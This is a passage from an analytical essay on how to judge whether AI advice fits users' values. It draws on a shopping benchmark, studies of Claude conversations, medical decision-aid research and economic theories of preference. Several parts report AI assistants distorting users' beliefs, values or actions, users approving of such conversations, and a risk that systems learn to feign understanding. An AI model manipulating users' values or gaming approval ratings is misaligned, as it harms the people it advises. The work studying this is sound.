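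Saracay and colleagues point out that designers often can't avoid the step from values to options by measuring preferences for the options directly, because people don't yet know what they want. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not realise that boots come in different widths, so asking which width she prefers is no use until somebody explains the difference.

They represent such people with a model called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". Each simulated user has a target item, written x*, and the user's preference on any feature f, such as price or material, is whatever the target has:

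preferred value of f = φ_f(x*).

At first the user is aware of only a few of these preferences. If S₁ is the set of features on which she has a preference at the start, S₂ the set at the next turn of the conversation, and so on, then

S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₃ ⊆ …,

which means that the set can grow but never shrink. A simple question is enough to add some features, such as price. Others need examples, because people know what they like only when they see it. Still others need an explanation, such as how viscose differs from lyocell. Which features fall into which group varies from person to person.

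To test these assumptions, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state their preferences on ten features. They could answer, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after reading an explanation.

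The researchers recruited a small sample by word of mouth, but their results suggest that asking more questions is sometimes the wrong way to learn what somebody wants. The study doesn't show where the new preferences came from. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success and did not test whether different examples would have led the same person to a different neckline. The students in Ariely and colleagues' study also had no trouble writing down a price for a keyboard, yet their prices correlated with a random number.

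CoShop, a benchmark built on CoPref, has 100 simulated customers each for clothes, films and books. Each customer's target is the last item a real person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. An AI assistant talks to the customer for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the customer picks the target.

None of the five language models that Saracay and colleagues tested scored above 56 per cent for any kind of product, though newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received all of the customer's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to help the customer work them out. The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked, and none brought out more than 54 per cent of customers' preferences on average. Some customers also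 failed to recognise the right item when they saw it. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65 per cent of the clothes shoppers, but only 56 per cent picked it.

Nothing that CoPref's users learn can change what they want. Suppose a customer's target is a wool sweater. Telling her that wool is warm has the same effect as telling her that it itches, because the model records only that the assistant has explained the material. Either way, she now knows that she wants wool. Because her target is fixed, this is a form of discovery, although Saracay and colleagues call it constructing a preference.

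An assistant can still affect what the customer chooses. If it never mentions material, she can't tell the wool sweater from a cotton one that looks the same, and she may choose the cotton one. CoShop counts this as a failure, so it is a useful test of whether an assistant tells people what they need to know. It can't test whether an assistant talks people into wanting something else, because its customers' preferences never change.

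For many purchases, the fixed target is a sensible simplification. A hiker with wide feet needs wide boots even if she has never heard of boot widths. The simplification is less convincing for matters of taste, because a past purchase shows only what someone chose from one shop's selection, and they might have been equally happy with another sweater. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise preferences that had seemed settled.

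Applying CoPref to the job offer would mean assuming that one of the two lives is already the woman's target and that she only has to learn enough to recognise it. If she could reasonably end up preferring either life, there is no target x* for the chatbot to find, and a benchmark that supplied one would score the chatbot against an answer the researchers had made up.

### Looking for changed values in a transcript

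Unlike the simulated customers, real users might be talked out of their preferences. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a value judgement inauthentic when it does not fit the person's own values. Their example is somebody deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She may understand the forest's ecological importance, yet an AI assistant may pressure her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should take priority. A change in the opposite direction would also count.

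Most of their figures concern the potential for harm. A language model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions on a four-step scale. Its ratings matched a human's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one step 96 per cent of the time. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

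They also looked for actual distortion. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no case of a distorted value judgement. In some of the cases of distorted action, users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted. These users came back and expressed deep regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

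These users could complain because they still had the values that the message violated, but a person whose values have changed has no such reason to object. Suppose a chatbot leads the woman to care enough about her career to prefer moving. The transcript will show her thinking the matter over and reaching a conclusion she is happy with. This method would detect the change only if she noticed it, regretted it and told the chatbot so in the same conversation. The method is therefore likely to find changes that are incomplete or wear off quickly, and to miss the ones that last.

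The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that values don't change, as Sharma and colleagues stress. They compare such changes to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later. They also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgement on which to test their classifier.

The ratings of potential harm have a related gap, because they can't show whether a user's judgement fits her values. They mainly track whether the user or the AI is making the judgement, so they can be given without anyone knowing what the user values. The instructions give the lowest rating to conversations in which the AI asks what matters to the user and she reaches her own conclusion. This is a reasonable way to separate helping someone think from taking over her judgement. But the chatbots in Rahman's experiment were also instructed to help people think without recommending anything,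 and people's priorities still shifted.

The word "inauthentic" depends on an assumption about where values come from. Sharma and colleagues describe values as something each person "must discover", and they mean broad principles of the kind Schwartz studies. This is plausible for the principles, since people's broad priorities are fairly stable, but less plausible for a judgement about one forest. Someone who cares about both nature and her neighbours' jobs may never have had to weigh a particular wood against a particular building project. If an assistant could lead her to either conclusion, both might be compatible with everything she valued before, in which case there would be no authentic judgement for the assistant to distort.

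### When the user says it fits

The remaining option is to ask users what they think of the advice. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs were also rated more favourably than average. Those in which users had acted against their values were rated less favourably, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. Users seem to give lower ratings to harmful conversations mainly when they have noticed the harm.

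The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The ratings also don't show that training on approval must make a system worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, which predicts what people will like, to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so selecting for predicted approval neither increased nor reduced disempowerment much.

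People can also feel that different advice fits them. In Park and colleagues' study, 95 participants explained why they had preferred one of the three chatbots overall. The most common explanation, which 31 gave, was that the chatbot matched their own thinking, values or choices. Nine of the 31 had picked the chatbot that matched both their decision and their reasons, 12 the one that matched only the decision, and 10 the one that matched only the reasons. Each chatbot did match something about the participants who picked it, but a researcher who asked only whether the advice felt right could not have told the three apart.

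Hegemann and colleagues wanted a more careful way of asking. They started from 1,429 questionnaire items in earlier research, and experts and statistical tests reduced these to 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight concern understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes" or knows why the user prefers a certain action. The other five concern what the system did, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted" or produced an outcome that didn't match the user's aim. These five describe failures, so the scoring reverses them:

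understanding = mean of the 8 answers

action = mean of (6 − answer) over the 5 answers

overall score = (understanding + action) / 2.

To check that the scale responds to real differences, the researchers showed some people videos of a self-driving car making a left turn either carefully or riskily. Others read a chat in which an AI travel agent planned a budget trip to London. One version planned the trip correctly, and the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The better version scored higher on action by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. Differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

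The scale can therefore distinguish a system that does roughly what people want from one that plainly doesn't, at least when they watch or read about it. Keeping the two parts separate is also useful, because a person may feel well understood by a system whose actions she rejects. But Hegemann and colleagues did not test the scale on people who worked out what they wanted during the conversation. A traveller who asked for London, England, for example, knew where she wanted to go before the chat began.

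The woman might be one of those people. Suppose a chatbot persuades her to move. She rates all eight statements about understanding 4 and all five statements about failure 2. The 2s become 4s when reversed, so the overall score is 4. If the chatbot had persuaded her to stay, she could have given the same answers. She would disagree that it had led her away from what she wanted, because by then she would want what it had recommended.

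A high score means that the user felt understood and that the result matched her aims as she saw them afterwards. It also partly reflects trust, since both parts of the scale correlated with a standard measure of trust in automated systems (0.60 for understanding and 0.64 for action). Feeling understood is not always a good sign. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people felt better understood by a chatbot that had asked about their preferences, but they also let more of its mistakes through.

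Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might use the scale to train AI systems, but warn that a system might learn to give the impression of understanding without having any. They recommend combining the scores with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. These measures would help to expose a travel agent that sounds sympathetic and books the wrong city, but not a chatbot that had changed what the woman wanted, because she would both say she wanted the new job and take it.

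## What has medicine learned from checking choices against patients' values?

Medical researchers had to measure whether choices fit people's values long before chatbots gave advice. For many conditions, two treatments are both medically reasonable, and the better one depends on what the patient cares about. Researchers therefore judge the decision by whether a well-informed patient picked the treatment that fits her values, which they call values congruence. Their trials suggest that good information helps people a great deal, but also that the same patient can pass one test of congruence and fail another.

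### What a decision aid contains

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that supplements a consultation with a clinician. According to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, an aid states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people think about which features matter most to them. Researchers call this last part values clarification. Some aids only encourage patients to think about their values, while others give them an exercise to complete.

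People with early-stage lung cancer, for example, can often choose between surgery and a precise, high-dose form of radiotherapy called SABR. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues compared two exercises for this choice in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024). In one, people ranked the features of the treatments by importance. The other used adaptive conjoint analysis, in which people rate combinations of features and a computer chooses each new combination based on their earlier answers. The computer infers what matters most to them from their trade-offs.

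*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists thirteen kinds of exercise. Patients may also divide a budget of points among the features of the options, say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a lasting health problem, or watch several characters make the decision and pick the one they identify with.

### Turning values into a score

A common measure for screening tests is the Multi-dimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), which Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, explain the scoring. A patient answers eight questions about the test and rates her attitude to it on four seven-point scales, and researchers record whether she has it. If K is her knowledge score and A her attitude score, her choice counts as informed when

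K > 4, and either A > 22 and she has the test, or A ≤ 22 and she does not.

The cut-offs are medians, so they depend on how other people answered. If each attitude scale runs from 1 to 7, the total ranges from 4 to 28, with a midpoint of 16. A woman who scores 20 leans towards the test, but the MMIC classes her attitude as negative. If she has the test, she appears to have acted against her values, although a cut-off of 16 would class the same choice as consistent with them.

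Other researchers have changed the criteria for an informed choice. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* (2023), a Dutch study of pregnant women, counts middling attitudes as neither positive nor negative, and also measures whether the women deliberated. In *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, Reder and Kolip (2017) point out that the number of informed choices in a trial depends on which components and cut-offs the researchers use.

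The MMIC has questions about the test itself, so it measures a preference. Researchers who study treatments more often ask patients about features, such as side effects, and use the answers to predict which treatment each patient should prefer. Yılmaz and colleagues used the feature that mattered most to each person, and counted a choice as congruent if the person chose the treatment that does better on that feature. Other researchers use all the features and compare weighted totals, like those worked out earlier for the job offer.

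These two methods can disagree about the same patient. Suppose a man with lung cancer divides 100 points among three features, and his decision aid tells him which treatment does better on each. (The example is invented and is no guide to the treatments.)

| Feature | His points | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance that the cancer returns | 40 | Surgery |
| Avoiding an operation | 35 | Radiotherapy |
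| Getting back to normal quickly | 25 | Radiotherapy |

He chooses radiotherapy, but his top feature favours surgery, so the top-feature method classifies his choice as incongruent. If the better treatment on each feature scores 1 and the other scores 0, radiotherapy's weighted total is 60 and surgery's is 40, so the weighted-total method classifies the same choice as congruent. The classification can also depend on how the designer lists the features. If the designer had combined the last two into one, and the patient had given it 60 points, both methods would have classified his choice as congruent.

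Another approach uses regression to estimate how ratings across a whole group of patients relate to the treatments they chose. Researchers may then count a choice as congruent if the model predicts it from that patient's ratings. This avoids deciding in advance which treatment fits which rating, but the weight given to each rating comes from what other patients did. If the doctors at a hospital talk most people into surgery, the model will predict surgery for most sets of ratings, and a patient who resists them may appear to have acted against her own values.

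### What the trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 people and 71 different decisions. Only 21 of the trials, with 9,377 people, supplied usable results on whether people's choices fitted their values. In those trials, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as people who received usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result because so few of the trials contributed to it.

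The evidence that decision aids inform patients is stronger. People who used aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They also felt clearer about their values, but they regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't use aids.

The figure of 1.75 is harder to interpret than it looks, because some measures count a choice as a success only if the patient is also well informed. Sprosen and colleagues report that the MMIC, which has this rule, appeared in 44 per cent of the studies in an earlier review of congruence in decision-aid trials. Suppose that 40 per cent of people know enough with usual care and 70 per cent do with an aid. Suppose also that 80 per cent of both groups choose in line with their attitudes, whatever they know. The shares of informed, congruent choices are then

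usual care: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

decision aid: 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56,

and 0.56 / 0.32 = 1.75. In this made-up trial, the aid achieves the same ratio as in the review without bringing anyone's choice closer to their values. Real aids may well do both, and correcting false beliefs about a treatment is worth doing in any case. But a combined score can't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

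Witteman and colleagues give a better idea of what the exercises add, because they reviewed only studies that tested the exercise separately from the rest of the aid. Their review covered 33 articles on 43 exercises. In the 11 trials that counted choices conflicting with people's stated values, the exercises reduced such choices by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6). Many participants only imagined having the condition, but trials with real decisions did not give noticeably different results. The comparison with Stacey and colleagues is rough, since the two reviews measured different things, but it suggests that the exercises have a modest effect of their own.

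Decision aids are meant to help patients make choices that fit their values, yet researchers still measure this congruence less often than one would expect. Of the 49 newer trials that Trenaman and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Are We Improving?*, 36 measured knowledge and only 12 measured whether choices fitted values.

### Does the exercise create the values it measures?

In Witteman and colleagues' review, the exercises that most improved congruence used multicriteria decision analysis. The patient rates the importance of each feature, and a computer works out the totals and shows which option fits the ratings best. The researchers then check whether the patient's choice fits the ratings. Witteman and colleagues accept that the method's apparent advantage may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome".

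A harmless explanation for the advantage is that people may have clear priorities but be bad at adding them up, like Tversky and Kahneman's students before they saw the totals. A less comfortable explanation is that people rate the features in a hurry, see which treatment comes out on top, and go along with it, which would also raise congruence.

Some evidence suggests that the exercises also influence what people say matters to them. In two trials about bowel-cancer screening, the exercise affected which feature people named as most important, but not whether they intended to be screened or which test they preferred when the tests had no names. If people's ratings change and their choices don't, congruence can improve because their stated values have moved towards the choice they were going to make anyway. In a trial about prostate-cancer screening, an exercise built on repeated choices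 made men slightly less likely to name dying as the most important consideration. It also made them more likely to prefer an unnamed test resembling the usual blood test, but no more likely to intend to be screened.

Simon and colleagues found in a study of job offers that making a decision can also change people's ratings, even without any exercise. Similarly, a patient who is already leaning towards surgery may play down the long recovery when she fills in the form.

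Some researchers would reply that helping people form preferences is part of the purpose of these exercises. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* (2022) describes deliberation as imagining what might happen, forecasting one's feelings and constructing preferences. Witteman and colleagues think that an exercise can help people reason about the options and compare them as a whole, as well as retrieve values from memory. This is a good reason to use the exercises, since a patient who has never had cancer is unlikely to have already ranked the treatments. It gives less support to the score, because another exercise might have left her ratings matching the other treatment equally well.

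A trial could test this by assigning people to different exercises and then measuring everyone's values with a method that none of the exercises had used. If people chose different treatments depending on the exercise, and each group's choices fitted its own ratings, congruence would be a poor guide to which exercise was better. But the extra measurement might also affect the decision, and Witteman and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether measuring congruence biases people's choices.

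### Judging the deliberation

In 2010, Glyn Elwyn and Talya Miron-Shatz proposed judging how patients deliberate before they choose, hoping that good deliberation would lead to good decisions. Their criteria were whether patients feel they know enough, have worked through their emotions, and have imagined how they would feel about each alternative. These criteria don't refer to a ranking of the treatments, so researchers can apply them to patients who haven't formed a ranking yet.

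Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, in *Evaluations of Decision Support Tools Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, object that this leaves the choice itself unjudged. A patient could learn the facts, think carefully about her feelings and still pick a treatment that makes no sense given either. They prefer tools that combine the evidence with the patient's ratings and give an opinion on what to do. They also argue that no measure of a good decision is neutral. An inflamed appendix is there whether or not anyone measures it, but the quality of a decision depends on which criteria someone chooses and how they weight them. They acknowledge that their own fondness for numerical tools is also a preference.

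Somebody does have to choose the criteria, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. A measure by which any treatment the doctor recommended would count as right is worse than one that could sometimes show the doctor was wrong, and people with quite different preferences could agree on that.

Patients' own opinions of their deliberation are not a reliable substitute for checking their choices against their values. In *Trust in deliberation* (2015), Scherer, de Vries and colleagues found in three studies that deliberating could make people more confident even when they ended up with the option they would have chosen intuitively, and even when that option was bad. Yılmaz and colleagues found that the conjoint exercise improved congruence between people's choices and values, but did not make them feel clearer about their values or less torn about the decision.

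### When the patient can't answer

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, a relative or other surrogate usually has to decide as the patient would have decided, a principle known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and an ethical claim, that this is the right thing to do. According to a systematic review the paper cites, surrogates get the factual question wrong in about a third of cases. Written instructions would help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave none, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

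In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and preferences in imaginary medical situations. A model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a patient would want. Critics replied that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people of her age and religion tend to want.

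In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a predictor based on the individual patient, the P4. They would further train a language model on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts, and use it to predict what she would have chosen. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the proposal in favour of another AI tool, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends it.

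A predictor of this kind can't produce the ranking it is supposed to fit, as a chatbot can, because the patient wrote her messages before anyone asked the model about her treatment, and she is now unconscious and can't be persuaded. But she may never have had a ranking. Somebody who wrote for years about hiking and her grandchildren might not have considered whether she would accept a ventilator for a small chance of going home. The model can still give an answer, and it may be hard to tell whether that answer reflects a preference she had or a plausible one the model generated.

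The predictions are also difficult to check. Researchers can compare them with the answers of people who can still speak for themselves, but those people are usually imagining an illness, and their answers may depend on how the researchers describe it. A mismatch may therefore be partly due to an unreliable answer.

The woman with the job offer could ask a chatbot to make a similar prediction from her old messages. Unlike the unconscious patient, she could correct it, but hearing "you have always put your family first" might influence her decision as much as an open recommendation would.

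### From treatments to job offers

Language models are beginning to appear in decision aids. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a tool that uses a young patient's preferences and clinical data to propose up to two drug treatment plans. The researchers tested it with specialists, patients and a second language model acting as a judge. This feasibility study did not test whether the tool helps patients make choices that fit their values better. A trial of that would need a separate measure of those values, because the tool uses the patients' stated preferences to write its proposals.

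The same applies to a chatbot that asks the woman to rate salary, promotion and closeness to her family, adds up the scores and recommends the job. If she accepts, her choice will match her ratings almost automatically. Developers could adopt better practices from the medical trials by measuring what users know separately from whether their choices fit their values, reporting the results under more than one scoring method, and randomly assigning people to different advisors to see whether their choices differ.

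But her decision is harder to score than most of those in the trials. Patients usually have few options, and researchers can often estimate how likely each outcome is. They can't run a trial to estimate how likely she is to make friends in the new city. Witteman and colleagues warn that exercises with a fixed list of features may leave no room for patients to add their own. A list that suits most people with lung cancer is also easier to write than one that suits most people with a job offer. A chatbot could let her add Sunday lunch with her parents, which is an advantage over a printed form. But if every user has a different list, researchers can't easily compare their scores.

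Medical researchers also know exactly what they are testing, because everyone who gets a printed decision aid reads the same words. A committee can review the text beforehand and remove any wording that favours one treatment. A chatbot writes something new for each user, so its developers would have to look for slant across many conversations, including ones in which users describe the same decision in different moods.

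## Can the standard be rescued by correcting people's preferences?

Economists and philosophers, like medical researchers, face the problem that people's stated preferences depend partly on how they are asked. If the woman with the job offer would rank moving and staying differently after different conversations, an advisor could try to correct mistakes in her preferences before checking advice against them. Or it could rely only on the preferences that stay the same in every conversation. The economist Robert Sugden would stop checking advice against preferences and ask what opportunities she has. Each proposal rules out some bad advice, but none settles a close call between moving and staying.

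### What would she want if she made no mistakes?

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and firms can steer people's choices without forbidding anything, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan that they are free to leave. The aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein can't mean the judgements that people reveal by choosing, because they think many choices are mistakes that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that the judgement that counts in *Nudge* is the one a person would make under those conditions. They call this approach preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who, as they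 acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), does not fully endorse the approach.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a similar test in 1986 for what is good for a person. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition, in which A is an actual person and A+ is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's character, history and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, given A's actual position. Asking what A+ wants for herself would give the wrong answer. The woman's A+ already knows everything about the new city and has no reason to visit it before deciding, but she might well want the actual woman to spend a weekend there.

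According to *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), Railton thinks such values depend on natural facts, which hold regardless of anyone's opinion. If he is right, there is a fact about what the woman's A+ would want her to do, and the chatbot's advice either matches it or doesn't.

To apply either test, an AI advisor would have to find the user's mistakes and predict what she would choose without them. Developers don't usually train for this. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that they mostly work from revealed preferences, which people show by choosing, rather than the ideal preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Still, parts of the task are manageable. A chatbot can check the rents, point out a clause about remote work and add up the totals. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are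 plainly mistakes. When competing suppliers sell exactly the same energy and a customer picks a more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume she would rather pay less.

Infante and colleagues object that, in some cases, correcting every mistake still leaves the choice open. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. Infante and colleagues imagine one of these customers, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts don't determine how much health is worth how much pleasure, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that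 there must be a formula for this trade-off. If his reasoning leaves the question open, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards the food at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to it. His choices can therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could comply by picking a ranking arbitrarily and sticking to it. But nobody could find out which ranking he would have picked, and it would barely count as Joe's own preference.

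Infante and colleagues argue that anyone who purifies preferences in this way implicitly assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They suspect that this idea appealed to economists because they often build models by adding psychological influences to the standard theory of rational choice, which can make those influences look like errors. Psychologists have found no such inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming that one exists. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and uses the second to explain the goal of purification. This answers the objection about psychology, but it doesn't guarantee a single result, because there may be several ways to make a person's attitudes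 fit together.

The statistician Leonard Savage once had to choose between two ways of making his preferences consistent. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated the axioms of his own theory of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and noticed that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either decision. With the other 11, he was choosing between a sure $500,000 and 10-to-1 odds of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the sure money, so he reversed his second answer and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this kind of reflection, but they see no reason to think it led him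 to the only correct answer. A different layout might have persuaded him to reverse his first answer instead, and his preferences would have been equally consistent.

### Sunstein's reply, and two doubts about ideal advisors

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied to a related paper by Sugden. He thinks that the easy cases are very common. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medication but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking and is glad when a graphic warning on the packet finally makes him quit. In both cases, the person wanted the result before anyone nudged him. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 per cent said that they did. (Sugden objects that this sets the bar very low, and that opening the question with "Many people believe" was itself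 a nudge.)

Sunstein also describes a case much like the woman's. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he has to lose if he doesn't, and he agrees. If the doctor had instead advised against it, stressing how much he had to lose if he did, he would have agreed too. Sunstein accepts that "as judged by themselves" allows both outcomes. The criterion still excludes anything Thomas would dislike afterwards, but to choose between the two outcomes, the doctor has to ask directly which would be better for Thomas's welfare, or find out what informed people usually pick when they choose actively.

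In a reply with the same main title, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) points out that if Thomas's judgement depends on the context, it can't also determine which context he should choose in. Thomas might also agree to the operation, then look at a medical website that stresses the risks shortly beforehand and wish he had refused.

Sunstein's two suggestions would give an AI advisor something to say to the woman, but they work against the purpose of the value-consistency standard, which people adopted so that designers would not have to decide how users should live. An advisor that works out which life would be better for her needs a theory of welfare, and an advisor that tells her what informed people usually choose is reporting other people's preferences.

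A supporter of Railton might reply that A+ knows vividly what each life would be like, not just the facts about it. In the 1990s, two philosophers doubted that anyone could have this knowledge. David Sobel argued that A+ would have to experience the lives to compare them. If she lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Twenty years as an executive, for example, would change how it feels to settle near one's parents. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she might be no better at comparing them than the woman is now.

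Connie Rosati objected that people's characters limit what they can appreciate. An advisor who could fully appreciate both an ambitious life and a quiet one close to home might have to be so unlike the woman that she could fairly ask why this stranger's wishes should matter to her. If there are several equally good ways to turn her into an ideal advisor, and the resulting advisors disagree, Railton's test gives her no answer. Even if they agree, a chatbot would have to guess the wishes of somebody who has never existed, and nobody could check its guess.

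Some economists have nevertheless turned purification into a calculation. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They proposed estimating how far the answers exaggerate losses and distort probabilities, then removing both effects. Infante and colleagues object that a person who gives extra weight to certainty behaves as if she had misread the probabilities, but this doesn't show that she did. They would accept the same calculation as "regularisation", which means making untidy data fit a model. For example, a researcher studying where unemployed people live may have to fit people with two addresses or none into a model that assumes everyone has one.

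An AI advisor could regularise the woman's answers openly. It could tell her that her answers roughly fit equal weights on career and family, that they also fit a slightly lower weight on career, and that its recommendation depends on which she chooses. The advisor would be wrong to tell her that it had discovered what she really wants.

### Rankings that survive every acceptable conversation

Bernheim and Rangel avoid guessing what a corrected person would choose. They work from the choices people do make in different circumstances, and rank one option above another only where those choices never conflict. As before, C(X, d) stands for the options that a person is willing to choose from the list X in circumstances d, which include how an advisor presents them. Let G be the set of choice situations that count as acceptable guides to what is better for her. Then x is better than y, which they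 write as x P\* y, when

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that x and y are both in X.

In words, she never chooses y when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x either, because some third option may beat both.

Suppose the woman could come out of an acceptable conversation giving advancement any weight w between 0.35 and 0.50, the two values used earlier to show that opposite recommendations can both pass. Suppose also that she could ask for the new job with two days a week at home, an option she scores 8 for advancement and 5 for closeness to her family. The other scores are unchanged.

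| Option | Total at w = 0.35 | Total at w = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| New job, two days a week at home | 6.05 | 6.5 |
| New job as offered | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| Staying | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| The smaller firm | 2.35 | 2.5 |

Each total changes in a straight line as w changes, so an option that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. The version with days at home beats everything else, and the smaller firm loses to everything else. The rule doesn't rank the job as offered against staying, because each wins in some conversations. The ranking is therefore partial, but in this case it has a clear winner. If the employer will agree to two days at home, a chatbot can recommend that version without knowing exactly how much she cares about her career.

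If the employer refuses, the rule no longer separates the two leading options. A strict evaluator would pass advice only if the recommended option beat all the others, so neither "take the job" nor "stay" would pass. A lenient one would pass any option that no other option beats, so both would pass. Neither version of the rule gives the woman a reason to follow one recommendation over the other.

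As long as G covers every finite list of options and the person always chooses something, the rule's ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic her choices are. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, of all the rules that never overrule an acceptable choice, theirs ranks the most pairs. But because the rule never overrules an acceptable choice, whatever a person chooses in an acceptable situation automatically counts as unbeaten. So if the woman's conversation with the chatbot is acceptable, then by the lenient test she can't over-rely on its advice, whatever it recommends. The test can detect over-reliance only in conversations that somebody has already excluded from G.

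### Who decides which conversations count?

Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify situations in which people misperceive their options, and would exclude the choices made in them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be hit, so the choice is poor evidence of what they want. When the evidence is less clear, an analyst can mark a situation as provisionally suspect and report the results with and without it.

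A conversation fails this test if the chatbot invents low rents or leaves the woman believing that the employer never allows remote work. A conversation that is accurate but has four paragraphs on promotion and one line on her friends is harder to exclude. If she still understands both options, it stays in G, along with a conversation that has the opposite emphasis, and an evaluator can't use the rule to rank moving against staying. Bernheim and Rangel also mention excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate" people, but the evaluator would need to know whether a lopsided emphasis is manipulative, and can't learn that from her choices.

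Moving is better than staying if only conversations that leave w between 0.45 and 0.50 count, but staying is better if only those that leave w between 0.35 and 0.40 count. A chatbot's developer who could define G after seeing the results could justify either recommendation, so evaluators should define G beforehand rather than leave it to the developer.

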